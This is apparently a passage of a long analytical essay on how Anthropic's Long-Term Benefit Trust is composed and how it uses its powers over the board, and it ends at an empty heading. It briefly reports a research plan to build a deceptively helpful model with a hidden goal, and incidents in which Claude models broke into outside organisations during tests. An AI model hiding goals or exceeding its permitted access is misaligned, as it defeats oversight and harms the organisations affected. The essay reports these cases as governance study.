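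Shah, the only founding trustee left, will also be one of the first managers of the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which is to hold 5% of the company's shares. Kahn reports that the fund is separate from the Trust and may help people harmed by AI, such as workers who lose their jobs to it, as well as giving to charities. Shah's two roles could conflict, because a Trust decision that lowered the share price would leave the fund with less to spend on people in need. He might find such a decision harder to make than Bernanke would.

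A single five-year term, with one seat falling vacant each year, would deal with several of these problems. Trustees would have no renewal to worry about, nobody would stay long enough to dominate the others, and the members of a full Trust would average two and a half years' experience, nearly twice the average in October 2026. But it would not stop trustees from leaving early. Matheny, Christiano and Cuéllar all left within their first year, and none of them left because the term was too short. Cuéllar might have gone to Stanford as planned if there had been a one-year hiring ban.

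## How the trustees relate to the AI safety research community

A one-year hiring ban would affect some trustees more than others. It would matter little to Ben Bernanke, but a safety researcher would be unable to work for a year at Anthropic, one of the largest employers in the field. The people who know most about the dangers of advanced AI also have the most to gain from Anthropic's goodwill, so it is hard to say how many of them should be trustees.

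### Three kinds of connection

A trustee might do technical safety research, such as testing whether a model hides what it can do. Others might work in policy or philanthropy close to the researchers, funding their work or turning their findings into rules, or might only get advice from researchers. Someone who has run safety tests can notice from a company's results that a test was too easy, while a grant-maker is more likely to know whom to ask.

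| Trustee | Closest connection | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Technical research | Co-wrote early work on training AI from human preferences; ran a centre that studied how to make models report what they know |
| Jason Matheny | Policy | Published a paper on reducing the risk of human extinction in 2007; ran institutes that advise on AI policy |
| Zach Robinson | Philanthropy | Former chief of staff at Open Philanthropy, a major funder of safety research |
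| Neil Buddy Shah | Philanthropy, mainly global health | Former managing director of GiveWell, from which Open Philanthropy grew |
| Kanika Bahl | Philanthropy, mainly global health | Ran a charity that GiveWell recommended to donors |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Policy | Co-led California's study of frontier models |
| Richard Fontaine | Policy | Runs a think tank that has a project on AI safety |
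| Ben Bernanke | Advice only | Endorsed a book on the danger of superhuman AI |
| Christopher Stubbs | Advice only | Has written about the reproducibility of research done with AI |

Christiano is still the only trustee who has done technical safety research. Stubbs comes closest among the later trustees. In a statement Kahn quoted, Stubbs said he uses AI tools in his research every day. He could probably follow the statistics in a safety test better than most lawyers or diplomats, but he focuses on whether other scientists can repeat a result, not whether a model might escape control or help someone build a weapon. Cuéllar's connection was through policy. Besides his work for California, he served on a National Academy of Sciences committee on the social and ethical implications of computing research, according to CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust*.

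In 2023, Anthropic's lawyers, Morley and colleagues, called the trustees "a group of experts in AI and ethics". The description fitted Christiano and Matheny, but the other three trustees were mainly experts in running charities.

A trustee can take the danger of AI seriously without belonging to the safety research community. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that a superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Bernanke recommended the book in a published endorsement months before he joined Anthropic's Trust, so he evidently already knew that some people expect a catastrophe. He may not agree with the book's proposal to stop everyone from building such systems, since he later accepted a role at a company that is trying to build very powerful ones.

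All the trustees can take advice from safety researchers, and most of the researchers they can most easily reach work for Anthropic. In 2023 the company published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out when more capable models would need stronger safeguards. In it, Anthropic promised to share the results of its safety tests with the trustees and the board, and to have a staff member report to both every quarter on how well the company was following the policy. Trustees can learn a good deal from such reports, but the people who write them answer to the chief executive.

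### Links to effective altruism

Effective altruism began in the late 2000s, mainly as an effort to compare charities. Some of its supporters concluded that preventing human extinction would do more good than preventing malaria, and many came to see AI as the most likely cause of extinction. This history explains why the head of a deworming charity and an AI researcher could know the same people and donors.

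Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell in 2007. Open Philanthropy, which grew out of GiveWell, gives Dustin Moskovitz's money to global health and AI safety.

All five founding trustees had some link to the movement or to these two organisations. Robinson had the closest link, since he had worked at Open Philanthropy and then ran one of the movement's main legal entities. Christiano had advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions. Matheny's research centre at Georgetown University started with $55 million from Open Philanthropy, and Bahl's charity received large grants on GiveWell's recommendation. Shah had helped manage GiveWell, though only after Open Philanthropy became a separate organisation. These links are weak evidence of what Shah or Bahl thought of AI, because people can support deworming without having any view on AI.

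Anthropic's founders had close links to the same network. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million and disclosed its conflicts of interest. Christiano, who would become the one trustee with a clear record in safety research, was sharing a house with Karnofsky and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's future chief executive. Christiano and Dario Amodei both worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei, whom he later married, and he joined Anthropic in 2025.

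Some of Anthropic's early money came from the same circle. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder and longtime funder of safety research, led the company's first large investment round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. Most of the second round came from FTX, whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was then one of effective altruism's best-known donors. Luke Muehlhauser, who managed AI policy grants at Open Philanthropy, was a director of Anthropic until 2024.

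The founders have since distanced themselves from the label. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025 that she did not identify with the term and thought it somewhat outdated. FTX's collapse in 2022 had given companies a good reason to avoid the label, so her remark is weak evidence about whether the founders' beliefs have changed.

The Trust's links to the movement have also weakened. Of the four trustees in October 2026, only Shah had worked for an organisation closely associated with it. Fontaine's think tank has received Open Philanthropy grants for its work on AI, but it also studies defence for many other funders.

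### Loyal to the mission, the founders or both

Many safety researchers share the fear of Anthropic's founders that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* described the founders' strategy in 2023 as a paradox: Anthropic was founded to put safety first, but it believes that leading on safety requires building advanced models itself. Someone could share the fear but reject this strategy, or accept the strategy but think that Dario Amodei was the wrong person to carry it out.

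These differences would matter if a rival were about to release a stronger model and the founders wanted to shorten their tests to keep up. The founders could argue that a company that falls behind loses its influence over how the industry handles safety. A trustee who believed in the strategy might support them out of conviction, but one who shared only the fear would be more likely to ask why a few extra weeks of testing would reduce the company's influence so much.

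People in this community have broken with company leaders before. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over disagreements about safety, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025). Two of the directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had links to effective altruism. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and McCauley was on the board of a British organisation in the movement. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling highly advanced AI, resigned in 2024 and publicly criticised the company's priorities.

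But all of them were breaking with OpenAI's leaders, and Altman did not belong to their movement. It is probably harder to vote against a friend who shares your worldview and says he is acting on it. The Stanford professors in the Oracle case faced a milder version of this problem, and the judge still thought their ties to colleagues and donors mattered.

Shared convictions therefore probably make trustees more loyal to both the mission and the founders. This causes no trouble while the founders serve the mission well, but outsiders cannot tell which loyalty would prevail if the founders stopped doing so. Robinson's parting statement, which Anthropic published, could reflect either loyalty, because he praised the trustees together with the leaders they oversaw, admiring "the commitment Anthropic's leadership and Trustees make to safety".

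### The argument for a safety researcher

The argument that at least one trustee should be a safety researcher can be put in four steps:

1. The Trust exists largely to guard against extreme harm from AI, and judging the risk of such harm takes technical knowledge.
2. Trustees without that knowledge depend on the company's account of how dangerous its models are.
3. Trustees who depend on the company's account cannot judge whether directors are scrutinising it properly.
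4. The Trust therefore needs a member who can assess the account for themselves.

In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it needed an unusual structure because of "the potential for extreme events", and one of its examples, testing models for catastrophic risks, is technical work. The company's plans have since made technical questions more pressing. By Mowshowitz's interpretation of the prospectus, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI systems improve AI systems, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. A trustee would need to know whether people could still check the results once AI systems did most of the work.

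But the Trust's purpose also covers profit and the interests of everyone the company affects. Bernanke knows more than a safety researcher about mass unemployment, and Fontaine knows more about war. The first step is a reason to have one or two researchers on the Trust, but not to fill it with them.

An example in Vox's profile shows why non-specialists depend on the company's account. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, described a plan to build a version of Claude that would appear helpful but have the hidden goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. He wanted to see whether standard safety training would remove the deception. Hubinger himself pointed out that if it did, the deception might have been easy to remove, or the researchers might not have tried hard enough to create it.

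A trustee who heard only that training had removed a model's deceptive behavior might be reassured, but a specialist would ask how hard the team had tried to make the model deceptive, and might conclude that the result meant very little. Trustees do not depend entirely on Anthropic, because they can also consult government testers, outside evaluators and published research. But the hardest decisions concern unreleased models, which outsiders know least about.

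### Whether good judges of people are enough

The usual reply to the third step is that trustees choose directors and do not assess models. A hospital's trustees can appoint a good chief surgeon without knowing how to operate. They read references, ask other surgeons, and later look at how many patients recover. Similarly, Anthropic's trustees could check whether a director reads the safety reports, commissions outside tests, and has ever delayed something profitable.

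This reply works only if the directors, or someone else outside management, can do the technical part. According to a Reuters report on KSL.com, the board's safety and risk committee consisted of Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell at the time of the October prospectus. Narasimhan is a physician who runs a drug company, so he has experience waiting for safety trials while competitors move ahead. Liddell is a former White House official and business executive. Neither is an AI safety researcher. Of the six directors in place in early October 2026, only Dario Amodei, whom the board is supposed to supervise, had a substantial record of published safety research.

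A safety researcher on the board would close this gap at least as well as one on the Trust, because directors meet the managers more often than trustees do, receive more information and make the decisions. But the trustees would still have to recognise a good candidate, and a technical reputation is hard to judge from outside the field.

Besides choosing directors, the trustees advise the board and management on critical decisions, particularly those about risks and effects on society, Anthropic said in July 2026. Bilanz reports that the Trust can also stop company decisions. Morley and colleagues describe only a right to advance notice of certain actions, so Bilanz may mean that the trustees can stop decisions through the directors they elect. Even without a veto, people who advise a company on technical risk need to understand it as well as the people managing it do.

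Another reply is that the trustees can hire experts. They may request resources from the company, and the $8.4 million the Trust received in the first nine months of 2026 could pay for several good advisers. A group of advisers could also cover more subjects than one appointed researcher. Christiano's work on whether models tell the truth, for example, would not have qualified him to judge a test of whether Claude could help make a virus.

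Advisers cannot vote, however, and trustees have to decide whom to hire and what to do when advisers disagree. Courts have the same problem with expert witnesses, but each side usually brings its own, so the court hears both. The trustees hear regularly from Anthropic's staff but from critics only if they ask. A trustee who knew AI safety research could tell the others when to ask and which answers were evasive. Without such a trustee, the money for advisers is still useful, but the trustees may spend it on the wrong questions.

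Trustees also need public standing, which favours people like Bernanke. If he voted to remove a director over safety, investors and politicians would find it hard to dismiss him as an activist. OpenAI's directors had less of this protection when they fired Altman in 2023. They gave little explanation, and critics blamed effective altruism, which made it easier to ignore whatever reasons the directors had. Critics could respond the same way to a Trust made up of researchers from one movement.

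But a trustee's reputation helps only after the trustees have decided to act. A famous economist who never learns that a test was inadequate has no reason to use his. The replies therefore show that most trustees need not be safety researchers, but not that the Trust can do without any while its directors outside management also lack that background.

This is also why Mowshowitz's contrast between a good governance body and an AI safety body matters. Good governance includes choosing honest directors, managing conflicts of interest and making sure managers follow their own rules. A company could do all of that and still use a safety test that measures the wrong thing.

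### What bank boards suggest about experts

Experts would seem to make a board more careful. After the 2007–2008 financial crisis, many people blamed bank directors who did not understand what their banks were buying. At the start of the crisis, for example, only two of JPMorgan Chase's 12 independent directors had financial expertise by one academic definition.

Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014), in *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, found that American banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk in the years before the financial crisis. These banks performed slightly better before the crisis and markedly worse during it, which is a reason not to trust expertise alone. The researchers considered whether powerful chief executives had picked experts who would approve anything, but concluded that this did not explain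 the results.

An earlier version, *Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking* (2010), sets out the method in detail. The researchers studied banks with more than $1 billion in assets from 2003 to 2008, including 322 in 2007. They counted directors as experts if they worked in finance, held a finance job at a non-financial company, invested professionally, or taught a subject such as economics. They measured risk mainly by how much a bank's share price moved from day to day.

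Banks with a larger share of independent directors had lower risk, but banks with more experts among those directors had higher risk. Large banks with more experts also had a thinner cushion of shareholders' money to absorb losses. Banks' share prices fell by an average of 40% from the start of 2007 to the end of 2008, and having more experts, by a typical margin, was associated with a further fall of about 5%. After the researchers accounted for the banks' holdings of property loans and similar differences, this relationship disappeared in the full sample but remained among the larger banks.

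The researchers warned that this does not prove experts caused the risk. Banks that already wanted to take chances may have looked for directors who understood how. But experts could plausibly have encouraged it. Governments protect depositors and may rescue large banks, so shareholders keep the gains if a gamble succeeds and pass part of the loss to others if it fails. A director who understands this and works for shareholders may favour the gamble.

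Other evidence points the opposite way. *Board Financial Expertise and the Capital Decisions of US Banks* (Gilani, Keasey and Vallascas) followed 572 listed banks from 2001 to 2014. Banks with more expert independent directors aimed for larger capital buffers and rebuilt them faster after falling below their target. The effect was stronger where and when regulation was closer. It was also stronger when the experts still worked in finance or held several directorships there, which gave them more to lose if their bank failed.

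The studies cover different years and measure different things, so both could be right. Together they suggest that expert directors are better than others at pursuing whatever goals they have reason to pursue. Before the crisis they often sought profit from risk, and under stricter regulators they more often sought safety.

A safety researcher on the Trust would differ from most of these bank directors, because the researcher would own no Anthropic shares and would be an expert in what can go wrong rather than in how to make money. The closest equivalent in a bank would be a risk manager. Minton and colleagues cite a study by Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli, who found that banks with the strongest risk management before the crisis did better during it. But Minton and colleagues' own results showed no clear link between having a chief risk officer and lower risk.

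Still, the bank evidence is relevant to a researcher who shares the founders' strategy. Such a trustee could understand a model's dangers better than anyone else on the Trust and still support its release, because they thought staying ahead was the safest course. The other trustees might defer to that judgment as the expert view. That trustee's knowledge would then have made the Trust more willing to take a risk, as knowledge may have done in the banks.

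### A community that depends on the company

Many of the people best qualified for the seat have worked for Anthropic, receive its support or would like to work there. Observer reports that Leike now leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Hubinger came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest nonprofits in the field. As Anthropic hires such researchers, fewer experienced people outside the company can judge its work.

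Safety researchers outside Anthropic often need its funding or access to its models. Anthropic runs a fellowship that pays researchers to work on safety projects with its staff for several months, and some fellows later join the company. It also gives other researchers free use of its models. METR, an organisation that grew out of Christiano's centre and tests models for dangerous abilities, does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it relies on them for access to unreleased models. If Anthropic's founders and employees give away as much as they have promised, many more institutes could soon depend on money made at the company.

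Christiano is an example of how hard it is to find someone with the right knowledge and no ties. He once shared a house with Dario Amodei, and he wrote well-known papers with three of Anthropic's seven co-founders (Amodei, Tom Brown and Chris Olah). In early 2023 a team at his centre tested a version of Claude with Anthropic's cooperation. Under a strict reading of Oracle, he might have struggled to prove that he could fairly judge a director accused of being too lenient with Amodei.

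Senior academics have fewer reasons to please the company, but most still have some link to it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, started his centre on AI safety with a large grant from Open Philanthropy. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited scientists in AI, founded the nonprofit LawZero, whose backers include Open Philanthropy and Tallinn. Both funders are connected to early investors in Anthropic. Researchers at Google's AI laboratory may own shares in Google, which owns part of Anthropic and competes with it.

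These ties should not all be treated alike. A former employee who still owns Anthropic shares would have to sell them to become a trustee, and someone whose salary depends on an Anthropic grant should probably not become one. A trustee who wrote a paper with a founder years ago should disclose it. A grant from a donor who also invested in Anthropic matters much less, especially to a professor with a secure job. Tallinn, for example, has publicly supported a pause in training the most powerful models, so his grantees would be unlikely to please him by voting for faster development.

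A trustee could also be too hostile to the company. Some safety researchers believe nobody should build the systems Anthropic is working on. A trustee with that view might want directors who would close Anthropic's main line of research, even though the Trust's purpose includes the company's commercial success. Anthropic could reasonably object to such a candidate, but if it objected to every researcher who had criticised it, the remaining candidates would be those least likely to challenge it.

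The trustees had one vacant seat in late October 2026, so they could add only one researcher unless another trustee left. The other four would probably rely heavily on that researcher for technical questions, which would make the researcher's ties more important than an economist's or a lawyer's. The trustees could guard against relying too much on one view by also hiring an adviser from another institution, preferably one who doubts that building frontier models is the best way to make them safe.

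## What the trustees have done with their powers

The trustees have apparently elected four people to Anthropic's board. All four had been senior executives of large companies, and none was an AI safety researcher. The trustees filled at least two of the seats many months after gaining the right to do so, and since May 2026 the Trust seems to have had fewer directors on the board than it is entitled to.

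| Director | Announced | Background | When the Trust could fill the seat | Delay | Trust's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jay Kreps | May 2024 | Co-founder and chief executive of Confluent, a data-software company | By May 2024 | Not known | Stated |
| Reed Hastings | May 2025 | Co-founder and chairman of Netflix | July 2024 | 10 months | Stated |
| Chris Liddell | February 2026 | Former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors; former White House official | November 2024 | 15 months | Inferred |
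| Vas Narasimhan | April 2026 | Physician; chief executive of the drug maker Novartis | Not known | Not known | Stated |

The fourth column gives the dates Time reported in May 2024, when the board had five seats. The Trust gained its fourth seat later, when Anthropic enlarged the board to seven.

Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs the Trust, has given reasons for some of these choices. Advanced Television's *Netflix’s Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025) quotes him praising Hastings's leadership, philanthropy and commitment to dealing with AI's effects on society. Hastings had recently given Bowdoin College $50 million for research on AI and humanity, and had served on the boards of Facebook and Microsoft. When Narasimhan joined the board, Anthropic pointed out that he had overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines in a heavily regulated industry. Shah said the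 Trust wanted directors who would balance the company's commitments to its stockholders and to its mission.

These reasons are sensible, but they do not show whether the trustees asked candidates when they would hold back a profitable model. Hastings said he was joining because he believed in Anthropic's approach to AI development. New directors usually say something similar, and his statement is not evidence that the trustees were looking for a sceptic.

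Paul Christiano, the only safety researcher to have served on the Trust, left the month before Anthropic announced Kreps as a director. He may have helped with that search, but trustees from other fields chose the later directors.

### Who elected Chris Liddell

Anthropic credited the Trust with electing Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan when it announced them, but did not mention the Trust when it announced Liddell. By elimination, loops concluded that the Trust had elected him too. On its reading of the charter, common shareholders elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and holders of preferred stock elected Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the investment firm Spark Capital. The other four seats belonged to the Trust, and Liddell was the only remaining director who could have held the fourth.

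The business ethics professor Ewan Kingston drew the same conclusion in an online discussion, but changed his mind after Zach Stein-Perlman suggested that Anthropic was counting Daniela Amodei as one of the Trust's directors. The board's membership gives this suggestion some support. Between May 2025 and February 2026 the board had five members: the two Amodeis, Razavi, Kreps and Hastings. The Trust was by then entitled to elect three of five directors, so if the board still had only five seats, someone other than Kreps and Hastings held one of the Trust's seats. If that was Daniela Amodei, the company's president held a seat meant to provide a check on its management.

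Anthropic's wording makes Liddell a more likely Trust appointee than Amodei. When Narasimhan joined in April 2026, the company wrote that Trust-appointed directors "now" made up a majority. If Amodei had counted as one all along, they would already have held three of the five seats when Hastings joined almost a year earlier. They could have lost that majority when Liddell arrived and regained it with Narasimhan, but that explanation is more complicated. Whether the Trust chose Liddell matters because he is one of the two members of the board's safety and risk committee, and outsiders would probably trust him more in that role if they knew that it had.

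### The wait for a majority

The Trust's directors became a majority of Anthropic's board about 17 months after the Trust gained the right to elect one. This was still 13 months before the latest date in Anthropic's charter, but the company's public descriptions did not make clear that the Trust already had the right. Kingston thought it strange that in 2026 the company still used the future tense for the Trust's power to elect a majority. As late as October, Kahn said the Trust would "eventually" have a majority.

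Some delay is normal. Director searches often take months, and many good candidates have a conflict of interest because Anthropic sells to so many industries. The Trust also had only three or four members throughout this period, most of whom were running other organisations. These reasons might explain the ten months before Hastings joined. They are less convincing for the 15 months before Liddell did, particularly if the Trust did not choose him, because the third seat would then have gone even longer without someone from outside the company.

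The delay weakened the Trust's influence on the board, even if nobody intended it to. From November 2024 until Hastings joined, Kreps was the only one of the board's four members whom the Trust had elected, so the two Amodeis and Razavi could outvote him on anything.

### How one resignation ended the majority

Kreps resigned on 22 May 2026, 38 days after Anthropic announced Narasimhan's appointment. loops presumed that Kreps had a conflict of interest. His departure left six directors, and both loops and Kingston counted three chosen by the Trust and three by the stockholders.

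Suppose these six directors had voted on whether to release a powerful model before outside testers had finished with it, with the Trust's three directors against and the other three in favour. The vote would have been tied. A tied proposal normally fails, but by loops's reading of the charter then in force, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, so Dario Amodei could have approved the release. If the Trust had still had a fourth director who voted with its other three, the proposal would have lost by four votes to three.

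The tie-break helps the chief executive only when he wants a proposal to pass, because one he opposes fails on a tie anyway. The Trust's directors would have needed a fourth vote to pass their own proposal for a delay. If they had proposed dismissing Amodei, his conflict of interest would have barred him from breaking a tie, but the tie would still have kept him in his job. He could have been dismissed only if he also had to abstain from the vote, which would have let the Trust's directors win by three to two.

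Directors do not always vote in blocs. Razavi, who comes from an investment firm rather than Anthropic's management, might have supported a delay that protected the company's long-term value, and one of the Trust's own directors might have opposed it. But the structure is meant to let the Trust's directors prevail when everyone else on the board disagrees with them, and they could not do that with three of six votes.

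The seat was still empty on 7 October, and there is no known report that anyone had filled it by 19 November, when Anthropic's shares began trading. When The Standard described the board in late October, it named Hastings as lead independent director and mentioned nobody who had joined since Kreps left. If the seat stayed empty until the listing, the Trust's directors held a majority for only about 5% of the two years after the Trust became entitled to one.

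Anthropic wrote accurately in its October prospectus that the Class T directors would make up a majority of the board's "authorized members", which refers to the number of seats, whether or not they are filled. The Trust has four of the seven authorised seats. But only sitting directors can vote, and the Trust had apparently elected three of the six.

### Whether the trustees could have filled the seat

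Before the listing, the trustees could apparently have elected a new director as soon as they agreed on one. The Trust was the only holder of the Class T share, so they probably did not need to call a shareholder meeting. An empty seat would do little harm under such a rule if the trustees had a suitable candidate ready and heard about any dispute in time.

The trustees may have had good reason to wait. Anthropic submitted its draft prospectus ten days after Kreps left. Directors of a company going public can be personally liable for errors in the final version, so a careful candidate might have preferred to join afterwards.

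Filling the seat after the listing is probably harder. An Associated Press article carried by Boston 25 News confirms HeadTopics's report that the Trust needs the nominating committee's consent to appoint or remove its fourth director. Harvard law professor Jesse Fried also thinks a founder-controlled committee can help overrule one of the Trust's four choices, according to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026). An account of the earlier charter by loops mentioned no such condition.

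If the condition was new, the trustees had about six months to fill the seat without anyone's permission and did not do so. The new rule would also have protected anyone they elected in that time, because the trustees could not later have been pressed into removing that person without the committee's agreement. The rule also limits the trustees' options when a director disappoints them. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press that trustees who disagree with their directors "may not be able to remove a majority".

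There is no known case of the trustees removing a director. They may never have had cause to.

### Advance notice and information

Trustees can act through the board only on matters they know about. loops gives two examples of decisions Anthropic must tell the Trust about in advance: the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of the company's shares. Handing a model to another company or a government would be very hard to undo, because the recipient could copy it.

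An ordinary product release may not count as a transfer, since customers generally use Claude on computers that Anthropic or its partners control. If it does not, the trustees would have to rely on the company's regular safety reports or on their right to request information. That right is broad, but it is most useful to trustees who already suspect a problem, because those who do not know that a test went badly have no reason to ask for the results.

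The trustees also need notice early enough to act on it. Before Anthropic listed its shares, trustees who learned of a dangerous transfer while the board was split three to three might have had to find a new director before they could stop it. Filling the fourth seat now apparently requires the committee's consent as well, so even a few weeks' notice might not be enough.

### Advice to the company

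The trustees can also advise the company, a role Anthropic emphasized in its 2026 announcements. In January, Anthropic wrote that the Trust helped by selecting directors and by advising the board and leadership on AI's benefits and risks. In July, it called the Trust a check on how the company develops and deploys AI. Shah described the Trust more narrowly in April, saying its role was to appoint directors who would strike the right balance.

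Advice may be the trustees' most effective tool in ordinary times. It does not require a board majority, and a chief executive can accept it without embarrassment. One question from Ben Bernanke about a forecast of job losses might change a plan more easily than a new director could.

People who help make a decision are poorly placed to judge it later. Since 2002, American law has barred auditors from selling many consulting services to the companies they audit, partly to keep them from checking their own work. A trustee who had advised Anthropic to release a model would be in a similar position if the release went wrong, because removing the directors who approved it would mean admitting to the same mistake. The trustees could reduce this problem by keeping a written record of their advice, including any warnings that management rejected.

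### The 2026 rewrite of the safety policy

Anthropic's main safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, also gave the trustees a formal advisory role. From the first version in 2023, the board had to approve any changes after consulting the Trust. The trustees could object to a change, but the policy did not give them a veto.

Anthropic replaced the policy with a new version on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Supporters can argue that a careful company that stops alone only lets a less careful one get ahead. Critics can answer that a promise to pause matters most when competition makes pausing hard.

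If Anthropic followed its own rule, it consulted the Trust, whose three members were Shah, Richard Fontaine and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had joined a month earlier. The Trust had elected at most three of the board's six members, and Liddell had been a director for 11 days. The trustees had been entitled to a board majority for 15 months but did not have one when the board considered one of its most important safety decisions. The Trust's directors might have blocked the change with a tie, unless the chief executive could already break ties. If they supported the change, a fourth director would have made no difference.

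### What is known of the trustees' positions

Most of the trustees' widely quoted statements come from Anthropic's announcements and express hopes for the company without taking a position on any particular decision. Bernanke said on joining that AI's effects would depend partly on the institutions people built around it. Christopher Stubbs said that, as a grandfather, he wanted to help make AI benefit humanity in the long term. Announcements welcoming new trustees are unlikely to include criticism of the company. In interviews or talks, trustees may have commented more specifically on the new safety policy or on the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, in which Claude models broke into three outside organisations during badly configured tests.

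The new voting rules may be better evidence about the trustees than their statements are. Under Delaware law, holders of a class of stock can normally vote as a class on any charter amendment that would weaken that class's special rights. The Trust holds all the Class T stock, so the trustees probably had to approve the committee's power over the fourth director if Anthropic introduced it for the listing by amending the charter.

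The trustees could have had good reasons to approve it. They might have traded some control over one seat for better protection against shareholders who wanted to end the Trust, or accepted it because investors would not otherwise buy the shares. But approval would mean the trustees agreed to reduce their own power. This inference fails if the non-public voting agreement that loops described had already imposed a similar limit, or if stockholders used their power to override the Trust. The founders' 50.1% of the general vote is different because it applies to the other three seats and does not show what the trustees thought of it.

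### What an absence of public dissent can show

A trustee who never criticises Anthropic in public might agree with its decisions, change them in private, or pay little attention. These explanations differ mainly in what happens inside the Trust.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Records that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Trustees examine important decisions and conclude that management is right | Requests for information, written reasons, reports from outside experts |
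| Private influence | Management sometimes changes a plan because trustees object | Drafts from before and after consultation, letters of objection, rejected candidates |
| Passivity | Trustees hear about decisions late and accept what management proposes | Few meetings, few questions, lists of candidates that come only from the company |

The lack of public dissent is weak evidence about whether the trustees agree with management, work in private or are passive, because it is likely in all three cases. Suppose an observer starts by thinking the three equally likely, and expects no public dissent in 95% of cases if the trustees agree with management, 90% if they work in private and 99% if they are passive. These numbers are invented, but similar ones would give much the same result. After years without public dissent, the observer should put the probabilities at about 33%, 32% and 35%, all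 close to the original one-third.

Public dissent would be much more informative, since passive trustees would be unlikely to voice it. But even active trustees have reasons to avoid it. They could lose the trust of the managers who give them information, and now that the company is listed, a critical remark could also move the share price.

The empty board seat is somewhat better evidence than silence. Trustees in a serious dispute with management would want a fourth director as soon as possible, so a vacancy of several months suggests that they did not expect a close vote. They may have agreed with management or been passive, and the vacancy fits both explanations about equally well. A timeline of the search would help to distinguish them by showing whether the trustees had, for example, interviewed eight people and lost two to conflicts of interest, or had waited for the company to suggest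 a name. Anthropic could also publish how the Trust spends the money it receives from the company, since large payments to independent experts would be hard to reconcile with passivity.

The Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee, which Bernanke chaired, names dissenters when it announces a decision, publishes minutes three weeks later and releases full transcripts after about five years. The Trust could similarly make disagreement visible by publishing its votes on directors at once and its minutes after a delay, leaving out trade secrets and details that would help attackers.

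Openness could make the trustees' discussions less frank. In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018), Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat studied how discussions in the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee changed after members learned in 1993 that the public would eventually read transcripts of their meetings. Less experienced members came better prepared and discussed more topics, but debated less freely. The researchers thought the benefits probably outweighed the harm. The Trust might gain even more from openness, because outsiders have almost no other way to judge its work.

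The stock-market listing will make some of the board's activity public. Gadinis expects much more information to come out, and said the incentive for transparency could be as powerful as the other mechanisms in Anthropic's structure. A listed American company generally has four business days to report that a director has joined or left. If it knows that a director resigned over a disagreement about its operations, policies or practices, it must describe the disagreement. Anthropic would therefore have to explain more if a dispute caused another resignation like Kreps's. The rule does not cover trustees, so if one resigned from the Trust in protest, the company could still announce the departure without giving the reason.

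## How other companies' trustees and foundations are composed

The OpenAI Foundation chooses every director of OpenAI's business, while Anthropic's Trust chooses four of Anthropic's seven. But nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the board they oversee, including Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit corporation, not a trust. It controls OpenAI Group, the public benefit corporation that makes ChatGPT, through special shares called Class N stock, which are unrelated to Anthropic's Class N shares. The Foundation's directors elect new directors, just as Anthropic's trustees elect new trustees.

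### The Foundation's directors

OpenAI's *Our structure* names eight directors. The OpenAI Foundation has since added David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards, and in September 2026 it added Paul Christiano. If nobody has left in the meantime, the board looks like this:

| Director | Background | Company board |
|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor (chair) | Runs the AI start-up Sierra; former co-chief executive of Salesforce | Member |
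| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | Member |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer website | Member |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Former chief executive of the Gates Foundation | Member |
| Paul Nakasone | Retired general; former head of US Cyber Command | Member |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Infrastructure investor | Member |
| Nicole Seligman | Former president of Sony Entertainment | Member |
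| David Vélez | Founder of Nubank, a digital bank | Member |
| Robin Vince | Chief executive of BNY, a financial services company | Member |
| Zico Kolter | Computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University | Observer |
| Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center | Observer |

Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that Christiano was on the boards of both the OpenAI Foundation and the company, but the Foundation, which appointed him, calls him a non-voting observer on the company's board.

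Christiano, a former Anthropic trustee, now helps oversee Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI, as a director of the OpenAI Foundation. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, so he meets Nasdaq's requirement that former employees wait three years before they count as independent. He is still a senior adviser at the government body that grew out of the AI Safety Institute, but he will stay out of its work on OpenAI and all its model evaluations, which is a substantial loss for that body. He and Kolter give the Foundation two directors with the specialist knowledge to interpret safety tests, which no current member of Anthropic's Trust has.

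### What overlap does to independence

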